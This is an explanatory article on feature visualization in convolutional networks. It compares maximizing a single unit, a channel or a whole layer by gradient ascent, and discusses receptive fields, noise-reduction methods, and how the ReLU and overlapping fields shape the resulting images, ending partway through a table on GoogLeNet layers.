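# Maximizing a single unit, a channel or a whole layer in feature visualization

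## Convolutional activations and images made by gradient ascent

Feature visualization is a method for studying what a trained neural network responds to. A program starts with an image, usually random noise, and changes it in small steps to make a chosen part of the network more active. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the image often contains something recognizable, such as fur, eyes or the curve of a ball. Researchers treat the result as a clue to what that part of the network does.

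Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image. The part being maximized can be a single number, all the numbers that one detector produces across the image, or all the numbers in a layer. These choices tend to give different pictures, even from the same network, because of how a convolutional network arranges its numbers and how the program changes the image.

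### A layer's output as a grid

A convolutional layer turns one grid of numbers into another. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), an article in the online journal Distill, describes each layer's output by its height, width and depth. Positions along the height and width correspond roughly to places in the image, and depth is the number of channels.

In an example from University of British Columbia lecture slides, the input is an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel. A filter is a small block of learned weights, here 5 by 5 by 3, or 75 in total. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, and adds up the products and one more learned number, the bias. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so it yields a grid of 28 by 28 numbers. Six filters yield six grids,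 so the layer's output has the shape 28 × 28 × 6.

That output holds 4,704 numbers. Each is a unit with a channel and a position. A channel consists of the 784 units that come from one filter, and the grid of their values is the channel's activation map.

All 784 units in a channel use the same weights, as a lecture from the Stanford course CS231n explains, and each covers its own small part of the input. The six filters therefore have only 456 learned numbers in total, including biases. The layer would need about 14.5 million if each of its 4,704 units had its own weight for each of the 3,072 input values.

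Sharing weights also makes a convolutional layer translation equivariant, which matters more for feature visualization. Shifting the input shifts the activation map by a matching amount, so a pattern that activates a channel in one place will activate it in another. For example, a filter with the two weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor, so it turns the row 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 into 0 0 1 0 −1 0 0. If the bright bar moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0 0 0 1 0 −1 0, which has the same values one place further along. Real networks are only approximately equivariant, because of borders and filters that skip positions.

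After the filter, most convolutional networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In the small example, the −1 becomes 0 and the 1 remains, so the channel now responds only to the left edge of the bar. The pre-ReLU activation is the value before this step.

Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones, and their units depend on larger parts of the image. The region that can affect a unit is its receptive field. For a chain of $L$ layers, with filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$ (the number of places by which the filter moves each time) in layer $l$, the Distill article derives the width of this region in pixels:

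$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The UBC example continues with a second layer of 5 by 5 filters. With a stride of 1 throughout, a unit in that layer has a receptive field 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 pixels wide. With a stride of 2 in the first layer, the width would be 1 + 4 + 8 = 13, because each step in the second layer would span two pixels. In networks with many layers and several strides greater than 1, receptive fields soon cover a large part of the image.

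The formula gives an outer limit on the receptive field. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed that the influence of pixels follows a bell-shaped curve, with pixels near the middle counting for much more than pixels near the edge. They also found that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

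### Climbing the gradient in the image

Training changes the weights of a network and leaves the images alone. Activation maximization, the procedure behind most feature visualization, keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the name and wrote the task as follows, with $\theta$ for the fixed weights and $h$ for the activation of one unit:

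$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} h(\theta, x)$$

The condition under the maximum fixes the norm of the image, which is its overall size as a list of numbers. A first-layer unit before its ReLU is a weighted sum of pixels, so without this limit, scaling up any image that gives it a positive value would increase that value indefinitely. With the norm fixed, the image that maximizes the unit is the filter itself, rescaled to that norm. Deeper units have no such formula because their activations pass through several nonlinear steps.

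The practical method for them is gradient ascent. The program runs the image through the network and reads off the activation. It then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation rises as that pixel's value rises. It adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and starts again. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write one step as

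$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ the step size. The process stops when the activation reaches a chosen threshold or after a set number of steps. It finds a local maximum at best, meaning an image that no small change would improve, and a quite different image may score higher.

If a unit's value before the ReLU is negative for the starting image, its activation after the ReLU is zero and stays zero under small changes to the image. The gradient is then also zero, so gradient ascent does not change the image. A common solution is to maximize the pre-ReLU activation instead. In lecture slides, Vogt also recommends using the pre-ReLU activation when the aim is to make a unit as negative as possible.

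Gradient ascent maximizes a single number, called the objective, so applying it to a layer like the one above requires a way to reduce 4,704 activations to one number. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sets out the main options, and later work has largely kept their form. In the table, $a_{i,j,c}(x)$ is the activation that image $x$ produces at row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $c$, in a layer of height $H$ and width $W$. The last column gives the number of units that enter the objective in the 28 × 28 × 6 example.

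| Objective | Quantity to maximize | Units involved |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | $a_{i,j,c}(x)$ for one position and one channel | 1 |
| Channel | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j,c}(x)$ for one channel | 784 |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{i,j,c} a_{i,j,c}(x)^2$ | 4,704 |

Some programs use a sum and others use a mean. The two differ by a constant factor, so the same image maximizes both, but the factor changes the effective step size and the weight of any penalty added to the objective. Olah and his coauthors also list the class scores at the end of a classifier, such as the score for "banana". A class score has no position, so there is no difference between a unit and a channel.

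### Noise and the remedies for it

Plain gradient ascent on pixels works badly because, as the activation rises, the image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that a person can't recognize as anything. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for a classifier's "bell pepper" output, in which the network classifies the image as a bell pepper although it looks like colored static to a person.

Unconstrained gradient ascent tends to produce images that don't look like photographs, for at least two reasons. Natural photographs occupy very little of the enormous space of possible images, so the search can raise an activation in many ways that never occur in photographs. The gradient also favors fine patterns. Olah and colleagues trace part of this to strides and to pooling, which merges neighboring values into one. When the program works backward through these operations, some pixels receive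 more of the gradient than their neighbors, which produces a checkerboard. They add that nobody fully understands why the fine patterns form. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them.

The tutorial for Lucid, a software library for feature visualization, gives an example of the problem. It maximizes channel 476 in the mixed4a layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and prints the objective after 512 steps. The objective is about 1,196 with random shifts, rescaling and rotation of the image during the ascent, about 1,853 with only random shifts of at most two pixels, and about 2,420 with none of these changes. These are single runs, but the setting most prone to noise gave the highest value, so a high objective value does not indicate that an image is informative.

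Researchers have tried many remedies, and three are in common use.

**Frequency penalties** reduce the noise directly. The program maximizes $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R$ grows with unwanted detail. Total variation, one such penalty, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken edges, because edges are fine detail too. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, does somewhat better.

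**Random transformations** change the image before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect when the image moves, while an eye or a wheel keeps its effect. For most pictures in their article, Olah and his coauthors shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Random shifting is called jitter.

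With **Fourier parameterization**, the program adjusts the strengths of the waves, from coarse to fine, that add up to the image, instead of adjusting pixel values. It scales them so that all frequencies start with equal energy, and it usually separates the color values, which are strongly correlated in photographs. The possible images and the best among them stay the same, but each step goes in a different direction, so the ascent reaches a different local maximum.

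Without the scaling, the Fourier transform amounts to a rotation of the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as before. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write that working with frequencies inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts, but their printed algorithm has no scaling step and would not have that effect by itself. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their version only speeds up the ascent or also steers it toward smoother images. Ordinary ascent keeps improving with more steps, which suggests that the change only adds speed. But the change also reduces fine patterns even with every other remedy switched off, which suggests that it steers the ascent too.

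The Lucid tutorial includes two 512-step runs that maximize channel 2 of the same layer with the library's standard transformations. The score reached about 809 when optimizing pixels and about 1,191 when optimizing scaled frequencies with separated colors. Since a penalty would have lowered the score, the increase suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from easier optimization.

Other methods restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. These images look the most realistic, but they are harder to interpret because a convincing detail, such as a feather, may come from the second network rather than the one under study.

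### From 2009 to 2017

Nguyen and colleagues present activation maximization as the artificial counterpart of neuroscientists' search for a cell's preferred stimulus. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. In activation maximization, a computer can instead construct the stimulus from scratch.

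Erhan and colleagues did so for two kinds of network with up to three hidden layers. They trained some networks on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and others on 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. Each run began with random pixels, and after every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training data. They too maximized the value before the nonlinearity, which is the unit's total input plus its bias.

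They started the search for each unit from nine random images. Their main finding, which surprised them, was that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They took this as a sign that a unit's response has a single dominant peak, at least in networks like theirs. However, according to the 2019 survey, runs from different starting points often agree in much larger networks too, even for units that respond to several unlike things, such as human faces and lion faces. Agreement between runs therefore does not establish that a unit has only one preferred pattern.

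These early networks were fully connected. Each unit had its own weights for the whole image, so units had no positions and were not grouped into channels. The choice between a unit objective and a channel objective arose only when researchers applied the method to convolutional networks.

By 2015 several groups were trying to reduce the noise in images made by gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization* attributes total variation, image blurring and jitter, among other techniques, to papers from that year. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints of this kind, called regularizers, and came with a free tool that showed a network's activations live as it processed webcam video.

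In June 2015, the Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) brought the method to a wide public. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from noise and produced images for particular classes, while requiring neighboring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells had muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. The images thus revealed a mistake in what the network had learned. The post also described a procedure in which the user picks a whole layer and the program strengthens whatever that layer already responds to in a photograph. Lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers added animals and buildings. Google Research then released the code, and the technique became known as DeepDream.

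The 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert brought this work together by showing the objectives side by side and comparing methods for reducing noise. It also published a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet. The accompanying code became Lucid, which other developers adapted for PyTorch as Lucent.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

The meaning of "neuron" matters when comparing published pictures. In teaching material such as the Stanford course notes, the neurons of a convolutional layer fill a block with width, height and depth, so a neuron is a single unit. The table of objectives in *Feature Visualization* uses the word the same way, giving a neuron two coordinates for its position and one for its channel.

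Most of the images in that article come from the channel objective, according to its text, and the caption of an early figure describes a neuron as "layer mixed4a, unit 11", with no position. The Lucid tutorial introduces its first example with "Visualizing a neuron is easy!" and then maximizes "mixed4a_pre_relu:476". For "another neuron", it calls `objectives.channel`.

According to Lucent's documentation, a layer name followed by a colon and a number selects the channel objective. For example, "mixed4a:476" selects channel 476 of the layer mixed4a, and Lucent's *Native Objectives* page specifies that the program averages over all positions. To maximize a single unit, a user has to call a separate function, `neuron`. The position is optional in this function, and if the user leaves it out, Lucent uses the unit at the center of the grid. A grid with an even number of rows and columns has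 no exact center, so Lucent picks the lower right of the four middle units.

Survey papers do not resolve the ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and Zhu and Cangelosi define a unit as a "neuron or channel". A caption that gives a layer and a single number usually refers to a channel. If the code is available, the name of the objective function is better evidence of what was maximized than the caption.

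## Maximizing one unit at one position

For the unit objective, a researcher picks a layer, a channel and a position, and the program searches for an image that makes the activation of that unit as large as possible. Many users leave the position at its default. Lucent's default is the lower right of the four middle units, which is row 15, column 15 on the 28 × 28 grid of the earlier example. All units in a channel share their weights, so the position mainly affects where the pattern appears in the image and has little effect on what the image contains. A central position keeps the pattern away from the image borders.

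### From one activation to a gradient over pixels

Each step of the ascent starts with a forward pass, in which the program runs the current image through the network as far as the chosen layer. It then prepares a block of numbers with the same shape as the layer's output, writes a 1 at the chosen unit and a 0 everywhere else, and works backward from this block to the pixels. Luo and colleagues measure receptive fields with the same procedure. For any quantity $\ell$ computed from the layer, the chain rule gives its gradient at pixel $p$ as

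$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{i',j',c'}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{i',j',c'}}\,\frac{\partial a_{i',j',c'}}{\partial x_p}$$

When the first factor is 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for all others, the only remaining term is $\partial a_{i,j,c}/\partial x_p$, the rate at which the chosen activation changes with that pixel.

In the example with 5 by 5 filters and a 32 by 32 color image, the gradient of a first-layer unit (before its ReLU) with respect to the image equals the filter's 75 weights in the patch the unit covers, and is zero for the other 2,997 of the 3,072 pixel values. A second-layer unit has a receptive field of 9 by 9 pixels, so at most 243 pixel values can have a nonzero gradient.

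The same holds at any depth. A pixel outside the receptive field has no effect on the unit's value, so the gradient of the objective with respect to that pixel is exactly zero. Batch normalization, a common operation that rescales activations, is an exception during training because it uses averages over a whole layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that this makes the whole image the receptive field. A program for feature visualization should therefore run the network in inference mode, where the averages are fixed.

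The unit objective rewards a pattern in one place only, so a second copy elsewhere in the frame would neither raise nor lower it. Lucent's documentation accordingly describes the expected result as "only a single instance of the feature".

That expectation is most likely to hold when the feature is about as large as the receptive field. Inside a larger field, several copies may raise the activation more than one does. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, searched for sets of images that all activate a unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. In the layer conv3_1 of the image classifier VGG-19, they found a unit that responds to a grid of dark lines at any position and orientation. Maximizing such a unit gives a repeated pattern even though the objective involves only one position.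 Another unit in the same layer responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, so its picture contains a single, off-center shape.

### How large the region is

The receptive field sets an upper limit on the size of the features that a layer can recognize, as *Size Matters* (2021) notes. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a simple chain of layers, so the formula for receptive fields applies to it directly. A first-layer filter is 11 pixels wide and moves in steps of 4. The pooling layer after it takes the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighborhood, which widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. By the last pooling layer, the field is 195 pixels wide.

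Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared these widths with measurements on two networks of this design, one trained to classify objects and the other scenes. For each channel, they took the photographs that activated it most and covered an 11-by-11-pixel square at about 5,000 places in each, one place at a time. Where covering a spot changed the activation a lot, that spot mattered. They centered the maps of these changes on the position of the most active unit and averaged them. The table gives their averages for the network trained on objects. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

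| AlexNet layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) | Measured share of theoretical area |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.9 | 89% |
| pool2 | 67 | 36.7 | 30% |
| conv3 | 99 | 51.1 | 27% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.4 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 70.3 | 13% |

The grid sizes that Zhou and colleagues list match an image 227 pixels wide. In an image of that size, the theoretical receptive field covers less than 1 percent of the area at pool1 and about 74 percent at pool5, while the measured field at pool5 covers about 10 percent. The measured widths were nearly the same in the network trained on scenes, with 72.0 pixels at pool5. Widths varied between channels, with a standard deviation of more than 20 pixels at that layer.

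If the combined stride of all layers is $S$ and their combined padding is $P$, the field of the unit at grid position $u$, counted from zero, has its left edge at pixel $-P + uS$. The last grid of VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19, has 7 by 7 positions for an image 224 pixels wide. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists $S = 32$, $P = 90$ and a field width of 212 pixels for this network. The center unit has $u = 3$, so its field runs from pixel 6 to pixel 217 and leaves out six pixels on each side.

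On a grid of even size, the default unit is slightly off center. AlexNet's pool5 grid has 6 by 6 positions, again with a combined stride of 32, and Lucent's rule would select $u = 3$. With the listed padding of 64, the field then runs from pixel 32 to pixel 226 and is centered at pixel 129, while the image is centered at pixel 113. The grid, rather than the feature, would therefore tend to shift the pattern 16 pixels, or half a stride, right and down from the center.

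In many later networks, the receptive fields of the last layers are wider than the input images. The same article gives widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3, which usually take images 224 and 299 pixels wide. The receptive field of a central unit in such a layer covers the whole image, so it cannot alone explain why a picture would show one object in the middle.

### The effective receptive field

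This is partly because pixels near the middle of a receptive field affect the unit along many more paths than pixels at its edge. With three layers of filters that are each three values wide, the seven pixels along one axis of the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the unit. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

Luo and colleagues define the effective receptive field as the part of the field whose pixels have a non-negligible effect on the unit, and they measure the effect by the gradient. With $n$ layers of equal-weight filters of width $k$ and a stride of 1, the theoretical width is $n(k-1)+1$. The bell curve of influence then has a standard deviation of

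$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical width grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective width grows only with the square root of that number. For 20 layers of width 3, the field is 41 pixels wide and the standard deviation of the influence is about 3.7 pixels. Along one axis, the middle 15 pixels carry about 95 percent of the influence.

This derivation leaves out ReLUs and uneven weights. In experiments, random weights gave the same bell shape, and adding ReLUs made it only somewhat less regular. Training widened the effective field. In a network trained to label every part of street scenes, it grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, which is still only about 7 percent of the area of the 505-pixel-wide theoretical field. Zhou and colleagues instead measured the effect of covering parts of real photographs, and they also found that deep units depend mostly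 on a small part of their field. Together, the two results make this concentration one of the better-supported facts about the unit objective.

*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" to mean the entire region of the image that can influence a unit, which most other authors call the receptive field.

The optimizer affects how clearly the concentration shows in a picture. Plain gradient ascent on pixels changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the pattern fades toward the edge of the field. Many programs instead use Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient for that value. If Adam works directly on pixels, a pixel with a small but steady gradient changes about as fast as one with a large gradient, and the pattern can fill the whole field. The outer parts then look as strong as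 the middle, although they add little to the activation.

A limit on the norm of the image counteracts this because more contrast in one place leaves less for the rest. A change of a given size raises the activation most near the center, so the best image under the limit has most of its contrast there. Cadena and colleagues fixed the norm at half the average for natural image patches of the same size. They say they chose half because their synthesized images tend to concentrate at the center of the patch.

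### What fills the rest of the frame

In early and middle layers, most of the image lies outside a unit's receptive field. In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) maximized center units in ResNet-34 at three depths, where the receptive fields are 11, 27 and 59 pixels wide. The largest covers 7 percent of an image 224 pixels wide.

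If the program optimizes pixel values directly, the other 93 percent keeps whatever the starting image had there, such as random noise or uniform gray. Penalties and blurring can alter this area because they act on every pixel, but the unit's activation doesn't guide those changes. Jitter also widens the area that changes, because it shifts the receptive field to slightly different parts of the image from step to step.

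Kobayashi and Shouno started from an all-zero image and took 31 steps. Their pictures for single units resembled the average of the real image crops that activated the same channel. This is some evidence that the unit objective finds a typical pattern, but it comes from comparing a few examples by eye. They also report that the match becomes less informative in higher layers, where the average crop shows only a broad trend.

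Fourier parameterization gives a different result because each coefficient controls a wave that spans the whole image, so changing one coefficient also changes pixels outside the receptive field. Without frequency scaling, the changes from all the coefficients would cancel exactly outside the field, because plain gradient ascent would take the same steps as in pixel space.

The scaling prevents this cancellation. Let $g$ be the gradient over pixels, $F$ the Fourier transform in its length-preserving form and $s$ the list of scale factors, one for each frequency. One step of plain ascent on the scaled coefficients then changes the image by

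$$\Delta x = \epsilon\, F^{-1}\!\left(s^2 \cdot F g\right)$$

For example, suppose an image is a row of four pixels, the unit depends only on the second, and its gradient there is 1. The row is a sum of a constant, waves that repeat every four pixels, and a wave that alternates from pixel to pixel. With equal weights and $\epsilon = 1$, the change is 0, 1, 0, 0. If $s^2$ is 4 for the constant, 1 for the slower waves and 0 for the alternating one, the change is 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5. The second pixel still changes most, but the other three now change too, even though they don't affect the unit.

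The scaling favors coarse waves, so the area around the pattern fills with broad, soft patches of color. Adam strengthens this effect when it optimizes the coefficients, because it rescales each coefficient's update separately. *Feature Visualization* uses scaled frequencies and Adam for its pictures, although most of them use the channel objective.

To separate the pattern itself from spill-over, a researcher can replace everything outside the receptive field with gray and run the network again. The activation will be the same, because none of those pixels enters the calculation. For early and middle layers, making the image as small as the receptive field is an easier way to avoid the problem. Cadena and colleagues did this, which shrank the layer's output to a single position. For conv3_1 in VGG-19, the formula gives an image 24 pixels wide.

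Neither method helps when the field covers the whole frame, because the picture may then contain areas that could affect the unit but hardly do. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) notes that an ordinary picture of a single unit doesn't distinguish these areas from the important ones. The article therefore optimizes each pixel's opacity along with its three color values. At each step, the program lays the image over a new random background and multiplies the activation by one minus the average opacity. A pixel then stays opaque only if showing its color raises the activation by more than the added opacity reduces it. The background has to change because, over a fixed black one, a transparent pixel would be equivalent to a black pixel, and transparency would not mean that the area's content is unimportant.

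### Units that start below zero

Gradient ascent on a unit cannot start, as noted earlier, if the unit's pre-ReLU activation $z$ is negative for the starting image. The usual remedy is to maximize $z$ instead of the value after the ReLU, $a = \max(0, z)$, whose gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p} = \begin{cases}\partial z/\partial x_p & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } z < 0\end{cases}$$

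The small filter with weights −1 and 1 shows the failure and its repair. Suppose the unit covers two pixels with the values 1 and 0. Then $z = -1$ and $a = 0$, and the gradient of $a$ is zero for both pixels. The gradient of $z$ is −1 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. With a step size of 0.4, ascent on $z$ changes the pixels to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives $z = -0.2$, and then to 0.2 and 0.8, which gives $z = 0.6$ and makes the unit active. From this point on, $a$ and $z$ have the same value and the same gradient, so the repair does not change what the ascent maximizes.

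Zero activations are common. In networks with random weights, Luo and colleagues found that the center unit can easily be zero after the ReLU. This is more likely to leave the unit objective without a gradient than the channel objective, which has one as long as at least one unit in the channel is active. A uniform starting image removes that advantage, because all units in a channel away from the borders then have the same value.

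Some channels stay at zero even for photographs. Kobayashi and Shouno found 13 channels in the first pooling layer of ResNet-34 that were zero for every image in their validation set. A version of the network without its skip connections, which let values bypass some layers, had only two. For such a channel, starting the ascent from a different photograph would probably not help. The pre-ReLU activation can still provide a gradient, but the ascent may not bring the value above zero.

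Using the pre-ReLU activation prevents the target unit's own ReLU from blocking the gradient, but the ReLUs in earlier layers still block it wherever their units are inactive. Usually enough of these earlier units are active for some of the gradient to reach the image. If an entire layer blocks it, the ascent stops.

Lucid has a second fix for this case, which Visual, another software library, reimplements for PyTorch. It changes only the backward pass, where the code first computes the ordinary gradient at each ReLU layer. The code lets the gradient through inactive units only if the ordinary gradient is zero throughout the layer, and only where the gradient would raise a unit's value. Visual switches back to ordinary ReLUs after 16 steps, by which time the unit has often become active.

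A related proposal uses Leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so that inactive units still pass on some gradient. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) argues that ordinary Leaky ReLUs do not fully solve the problem, and uses a different slope for negative values in the backward pass than in the forward pass. With either change to the backward pass, the program no longer follows the true gradient of the activation, so even a small step can lower the activation.

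## Maximizing a channel over all positions

With a channel objective, the program no longer has to pick a position. It runs the image forward as before, then writes a 1 at every position of the chosen channel and a 0 in all other channels. Working backward from this block gives the gradient at pixel $p$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\sum_{i,j}a_{i,j,c}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial a_{i,j,c}}{\partial x_p}$$

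This is the sum of the gradients from separate objectives for the unit at each position. If the objective is a mean, each 1 becomes $1/HW$. On the 28 × 28 grid of the earlier example, every step sums 784 gradients, each of which is zero outside its unit's receptive field.

### Why copies raise the score

Because of equivariance, a second copy of a pattern elsewhere in the image activates other units in the channel just as strongly, so it adds to the channel's total. Lucent's documentation gives the same reasoning and predicts a feature "repeated over and over again".

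A limit on the norm of the image does not remove this advantage. Four separate copies at half contrast have the same norm as one copy at full contrast. If activation is proportional to contrast, as in a ReLU network without biases, each copy gives half the activation and the total doubles. In general, $n$ copies in separate receptive fields multiply the total by $\sqrt{n}$. If the program only limits pixel values to a range, every copy can have full contrast, and the total grows in proportion to $n$ until the frame is full.

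The frame fills up quickly because receptive fields overlap. In AlexNet's first pooling layer, neighboring units are 8 pixels apart, but their fields are 19 pixels wide. For an image 227 pixels wide, each channel in this layer has 27 × 27 = 729 units, but only 11 × 11 = 121 fields fit without overlapping. In the last pooling layer, one theoretical field is 195 pixels wide and fills most of the frame, though the regions that Zhou and colleagues measured are small enough for nine to fit side by side in a grid.

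Most pixels therefore receive gradients from several units. If one unit's gradient brightens a pixel and a neighboring unit's darkens it, the two partly cancel, and the copies compete for space. If the gradients agree, the same pixels can be part of two copies, and the copies merge into stripes, grids or stretched shapes.

### An example with eight values

A signal of eight values is enough to show both effects. The ends of the signal join up, so there are no borders, and its norm is always 1. The channel has one filter with weights −1, 2, −1, followed by a ReLU, so it responds to values that are higher than their neighbors. The table lists four signals as whole numbers, before scaling to norm 1, and their scores after scaling.

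| Signal before scaling | Most active unit | Channel sum after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One copy: 0 0 0 −1 2 −1 0 0 | 2.45 | 3.27 |
| Two copies: −1 2 −1 0 −1 2 −1 0 | 1.73 | 4.62 |
| Three copies: 2 −1 −1 2 −2 2 −1 −1 | 1.57 | 4.47 |
| Four copies: 2 −2 2 −2 2 −2 2 −2 | 1.41 | 5.66 |

One copy of the filter is the best signal for the unit objective, since no signal of norm 1 can produce a unit activation above the filter's norm, 2.45. The alternating signal is better for the channel objective, although no unit exceeds 1.41. It consists of four copies of the filter placed two steps apart, so the −1 at the edge of each copy overlaps the −1 of the next and they add up to −2.

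A signal of norm 1 has a channel sum of at most 5.66. Before the ReLU, the eight outputs always add up to zero, so the positive ones add up to half the sum of the absolute values. That sum is at most $\sqrt{8}$ times the norm of the outputs, and this filter multiplies the norm of a signal by at most 4. The limit is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\times\sqrt{8}\times 4\approx 5.66$.

Gradient ascent can reach this pattern from a single copy. At the start, the unit at the center of the copy is active and, more weakly, so are the units two steps to either side. Their gradients add up to 0 −1 2 −2 2 −2 2 −1, so the first step begins to add two new copies. This activates a fourth unit, at the signal's first position, and the gradient becomes 2 −2 2 −2 2 −2 2 −2. If the program rescales the signal to norm 1 after each step, the signal converges to the alternating pattern.

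Ascent from other starting signals can end at a different result. The three-copy signal is a local maximum because only the units at the centers of its copies are active, and their gradients add up to that same signal. Ascent from random noise can get stuck in a similarly uneven arrangement, which may help explain why copies in channel pictures are often irregularly spaced.

### The part that the ReLU plays

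Without the ReLU, the channel sum is zero for every signal, because each value enters it three times, with weights −1, 2 and −1, which add to zero. The gradient is the sum of eight copies of the filter, one at each position, and is therefore zero too. The ReLU prevents this cancellation by removing the units with negative outputs, so the repeated pattern in this example depends on the ReLU.

Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, explain that averaging over positions cancels the effect of a linear filter applied just before it, except at the borders. Their example is the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. Without a ReLU before the averaging, any such filter would become a detector of color patches plus some pattern at the border.

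In a deep network, earlier ReLUs still provide nonlinearity, but the last filter loses its spatial arrangement. Let $w_{u,v,k}$ be its weights, $b$ its bias and $a'_{i,j,k}$ the activations of the layer below. With a stride of 1 and no border effects, the sum of its pre-ReLU activations $z$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}=HW\,b+\sum_k\Big(\sum_{u,v}w_{u,v,k}\Big)\sum_{i,j}a'_{i,j,k}$$

The objective depends only on the filter's total weight for each channel in the layer below. Two 3 × 3 filters with the same totals but different arrangements of weights therefore have the same objective and the same best image. A 1 × 1 filter has only one weight for each channel below, so it doesn't have this problem. GoogLeNet combines 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters within each layer, so the problem affects only some of its channels.

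This complicates the usual advice to maximize pre-ReLU values. The objectives before and after the ReLU are the same for a single active unit, but they differ for a channel because the pre-ReLU sum also includes every negative unit and increases as those units become less negative. The Lucid tutorial's first examples maximize channels before the ReLU, so their pictures may not show how the last filter arranges its inputs.

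### Crowding in trained networks

The web article *Feature Visualization I* (not the Distill article of nearly the same name) shows how the picture changes as the objective grows from one unit to a whole channel. It uses a channel with 17 × 17 positions in InceptionV3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and adds one position to the objective for each new picture. A single unit visibly changed only a small area around its own position. But as units at the bottom right were added, rope-like segments near the top left kept changing.

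The author could not explain this, because units in a layer are usually thought of as independent. One possible explanation is that their receptive fields overlap. A new copy changes pixels that its neighbors also use, which changes the best arrangement for them, and the effect can spread across the image. The widest receptive fields in this layer are also about 350 pixels across by the formula, wider than the usual 299-pixel input, so a distant unit may have a weak direct effect that grows over many steps. The series does not distinguish between these causes.

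Some features cannot fill a frame without changing. Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, found this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn activations into images. They copied the activations of all channels at one position in a 16 × 16 layer to every position. Activations for fur produced fur everywhere, but activations for an eye produced one long, stretched eye at the top of the picture and fur in the rest. Copying the eye activations only to spaced-out blocks of positions produced a grid of separate eyes.

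Herdt and Maass set the activations directly and used a generator instead of a classifier, so their work is only loosely comparable to the channel objective. It still suggests that raising a channel everywhere works better for textures than for objects with a definite outline, since fur can be surrounded by more fur but an eye needs something other than eyes around it.

### From textures to objects in GoogLeNet

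The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows channel pictures for nine successive layers of GoogLeNet. The table gives examples from the appendix's descriptions. The receptive fields are calculated along the path with the largest filters, and the grid sizes are for images 224 pixels wide.

| Layer | Grid | Largest receptive field (pixels) | Channel pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 59 | Tiled textures |
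| 3b | 28 × 28 | 91 | More complex textures, still local |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 171 | Bookshelves, dog eyes, birds |
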